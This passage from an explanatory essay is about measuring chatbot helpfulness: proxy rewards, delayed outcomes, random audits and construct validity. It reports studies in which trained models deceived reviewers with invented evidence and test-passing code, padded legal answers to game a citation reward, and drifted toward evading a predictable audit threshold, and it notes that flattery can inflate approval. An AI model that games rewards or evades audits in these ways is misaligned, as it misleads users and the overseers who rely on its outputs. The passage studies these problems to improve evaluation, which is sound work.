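Training with the reward model built for the reading task raised the share of wrong answers that reviewers accepted from 41.0% to 65.1%. The model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the simple tests that reviewers tended to write. In both cases the reward had the same weaknesses as the reviewers, so exploiting the reward also deceived the reviewers. These were small models by current standards, and reviewers with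 more time might do better. But Wen and colleagues could measure the deception only because they had the right answers from people without a time limit and a fuller set of tests.

Superficial checks are even easier to pass. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a model on yes-or-no legal questions and rewarded it for citations, legal jargon and length. The model began to fill all the available space without stating an answer, and its accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%. Yet every case name they extracted from its responses to a held-out set passed an automatic check for plausible citations.

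Delayed outcomes are the nearest equivalent to counting deaths. A developer could check whether a student who used the chatbot passed the exam, or whether code it wrote still worked a month later. Lee and Kosorok (2026), in *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward*, show how to learn from a limited number of such measurements. After each action, their method uses a quick surrogate to predict the real outcome. It is more likely to measure that outcome when the prediction is less certain. The measured outcomes correct the predictions, so on average the method still learns from the real outcome. Over T actions with B measured outcomes, the bound on total regret is proportional to 1 + √(T/B), ignoring logarithmic factors. Measuring 1% of outcomes instead of all makes the bound about 5.5 times as large.

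The theorem requires an outcome with a definite value between 0 and 1, and for a general chatbot the developer has to choose one. Exam results, for example, don't measure whether the student understood the material, and a chatbot trained to raise them might teach only what the exam covers. Outcomes can also be missing for the people who matter most, as they were for the patients who died in the lorcainide trial. If students who get bad advice drop out before the exam, the pass rate among those who take it may be misleadingly high.

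User reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, but they depend on users noticing mistakes and reporting them. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 bad answers a week and users report 2% of them, or 200. If training doubles the number of bad answers but makes them so convincing that users report only 0.5%, reports fall to 100. A developer who tracked only reports would conclude that the chatbot had improved. Approval ratings can mislead too, because flattery can raise them.

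How predictable a check is also matters. Wang and colleagues randomly audited answers during training, replacing the proxy's score with the gold score and subtracting a penalty if the proxy had overrated the answer. With the expected penalty held fixed, auditing 20% of answers worked better than auditing 2% with a larger penalty. They also tried auditing only answers whose two proxy scores differed by more than a fixed threshold. Slightly more answers than expected then had score differences just below the threshold, an early sign that a policy can learn to avoid a predictable audit rule.

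### Construct validity

Psychologists have had to measure constructs, their term for quantities like intelligence and anxiety, without a correct value to compare with. A test has construct validity if it measures the construct it is named for. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces the idea to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl and describes two kinds of evidence for it. Convergent validity means different measures of the same construct agree with each other. Discriminant validity means those measures agree less with measures of other constructs.

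The simplest mathematical version assumes that each score is the sum of an unobserved common factor and an independent error. If λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ are three measures' correlations with the factor, then the correlation between measures 1 and 2 is λ₁λ₂, and likewise for the other pairs. Suppose a developer scores a chatbot's answers by expert grades, labelers' ratings and later outcomes, and finds correlations of 0.72 between grades and ratings, 0.63 between grades and outcomes, and 0.56 between ratings and outcomes. Then λ₁² = 0.72 × 0.63/0.56 = 0.81, so the grades have a correlation of 0.9 with the common factor.

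This calculation can't show what the factor is. If experts, labelers and the people who record outcomes all favor confident answers, the factor is partly confidence, but the numbers could be the same as if it were helpfulness alone. The developer has to add measures of rival explanations, such as confidence, length and flattery, and check that the helpfulness measures agree more with each other than with these. The measures should also use different methods, since two questionnaires may agree only because both are questionnaires.

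In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied these ideas to 56 benchmarks, standard tests for AI models. They grouped the benchmarks by what each was supposed to measure, ran 53 models on them, and compared the resulting rankings.

- Safety benchmarks for the same concept often ranked the models quite differently.
- Benchmarks for different abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as closely as those for the same ability.
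- In some cases, benchmarks with the same format agreed more than benchmarks for the same concept.

Accuracy on BBQ, a widely used benchmark for social bias, correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model. But a low correlation between two benchmarks doesn't show which one is wrong, or whether either is, because both could be valid and define the same word differently, as Desai and colleagues point out. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, offers a checklist for making such definitions and their tests more rigorous.

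When a system selects answers strongly, two good measures may correlate less among the remaining answers because all of them are good, as in Majka and El-Mhamdi's benign case. A weaker correlation after training is therefore a reason to examine the answers, but doesn't by itself show that they have become worse.

A theorem such as the one by Bartlett and colleagues limits excess error for every filter and every distribution of mail, including untried ones. Evidence of construct validity applies only to the systems and prompts in the study, so each new round of training needs new data. It also doesn't put a limit on the shortfall. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's recommendation example, a correlation of 0.8 between two measures still allowed a disastrous choice. Such evidence is more useful for showing that a measure is bad than for confirming that it is good. If several different measures improve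 on new answers, and flattery and length don't explain the improvement, a developer has good reason to believe that the new chatbot is more helpful than the old one, but still can't say how far it is from the best possible.
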